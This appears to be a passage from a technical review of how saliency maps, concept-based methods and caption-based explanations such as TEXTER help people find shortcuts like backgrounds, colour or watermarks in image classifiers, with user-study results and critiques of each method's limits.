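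| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. Nobody had told these participants about the snow, so this is good evidence that maps can help ordinary people discover a simple shortcut. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a smaller but significant benefit with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

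Colin and colleagues found that a map's faithfulness, measured by deletion scores, was at most weakly related to people's performance, and the relationship may even have been negative. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), by contrast, found that in a test with planted backgrounds, a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients was both more faithful than the original and better at showing the background. But that test compared maps with the known background, while Colin and colleagues measured what people learned from the maps.

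### Faults that lie on the object

Colin and colleagues suspect that maps failed with the foxes because they show only where the evidence is. Highlighted ears, for example, could matter for their size, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

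The same limitation can hide a shortcut completely. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish handwritten fives, all red, from handwritten eights, all green. A map can highlight the digit whether the classifier uses colour or shape. Blur is similarly hard to show because it is a property of a region, not a separate thing within it.

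### Explanations in concepts and words

Concept-based methods try to name the evidence. With TCAV, the user collects images that contain a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. A linear classifier separates the two sets by the network's activations h in one layer, which gives a direction v that represents the concept. The score for a class is the share of its images for which

∇S(h) · v > 0

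where S is the class score. If a small step towards "stripes" raises the score for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

In the 2022 experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had trouble with the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than maps did. When the researchers left the planted cue off the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and clean classifiers. TCAV can therefore help researchers check for a cue they already suspect, but not discover one they haven't thought to test.

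CRAFT, a method that Fel describes, extracts concepts automatically, so it does not need a list of them. It approximates the activations as a weighted sum of a few recurring directions, a ≈ Σₖ uₖdₖ, and then estimates how much each direction matters to the prediction. One direction might have its largest weights on rippled water. A person still has to look at images of the concept and work out what they have in common.

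Koller and colleagues use captions instead. They transplant parts of the classifier into CLIP:

1. They run the training images through both networks and standardise every feature map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They correlate the classifier's 22,720 feature maps with 3,840 maps in CLIP's image encoder.
3. They replace the CLIP maps with the classifier maps that match them best, rescaled to CLIP's range.
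4. They measure how this changes the similarity between the digits and captions about their colour or shape.

The changes pointed to colour as the main cue, and to shape after the researchers retrained the classifier on grey digits. A location map cannot distinguish colour from shape, although Koller and colleagues did not run attribution maps on the same digits for comparison. The transplant includes at most 17% of the classifier's feature maps, and the modified CLIP still matched some grey digits with colour captions. The captions also have to mention colour, so someone must already suspect that cue, and could test it more simply by recolouring some fives green and checking the classifier's answers.

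*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced TEXTER, a method that selects written descriptions to explain each prediction. TEXTER uses integrated gradients to find the six internal units that contributed most to the prediction, then generates an image that strongly activates them. A learned linear map converts the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's feature space, where TEXTER picks the descriptions that match best.

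For transformers, a sparse autoencoder first splits the features into units that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. A ViT assigned the generated image to the original class in 99% of cases with the autoencoder and 11% without it. The images generated with it therefore preserve much of the evidence for the class, though they may not show everything that mattered in the original photograph.

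The list of descriptions is the weak point for finding faults. A language model given only the predicted class writes 100 of them, and a VLM also given the image writes 30. A language model prompted to describe a horse will probably mention a mane and hooves but not a watermark. In one example, an earlier method explained a "cat" prediction with "cushions", while TEXTER gave "whisker spots". A classifier trained on many cats lying on cushions might well use the cushions, though Yamauchi and colleagues treat them as irrelevant.

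TEXTER's descriptions also matched its generated images better than the earlier method's descriptions did. This comparison is biased towards TEXTER, because it selected its descriptions to match those same images. A better test would be to plant a shortcut and check whether TEXTER's descriptions mention it, but the main experiments don't do this.

### Disagreement with people as an alarm

If shortcuts draw a model's maps away from the regions people use, developers could treat low agreement with human maps as a warning sign. They would need to check individual images as well as the average. Suppose a horse classifier's maps have a correlation of 0.5 with human maps on ordinary pictures and 0.1 on the 20% of pictures that have a watermark. The average is 0.42, which looks unremarkable, but sorting the pictures by agreement would put the watermarked ones at the bottom.

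However, the alarm would miss the coloured digits, because people and the classifier would use the same pixels. It would also often go off when nothing is wrong, because even the classifiers that match people best match them only weakly, and some cues that people overlook may be useful.

The VisFIS experiments suggest that disagreement gives some indication of errors, but they concern single answers and do not show how often it would distinguish faulty models from sound ones. People may also notice a mismatch and still accept a faulty model. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, most people who saw maps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds said the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it for sale.

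Training on human importance maps could remove this warning in two ways. It might make the model abandon the shortcut, as when Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on the grey squares. Or it might change the map while the model continued to use the shortcut, as in the example where the map moved from the water to the hull. The developer would then lose the warning even though the fault remained.

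The second outcome is also possible in practice, since Knights made a ViT's attention maps slightly more human-like while training it to keep the same outputs. But neither this experiment nor those with HINT and the harmonizer planted a visual shortcut and checked whether the maps still revealed it. A direct test could add a hospital tag to the images of one class and train copies of a model with human maps, with shuffled maps and without an explanation loss. If the copy trained with human maps kept a spurious score above 0.85 but its maps no longer marked the tag, the training would have hidden the fault.
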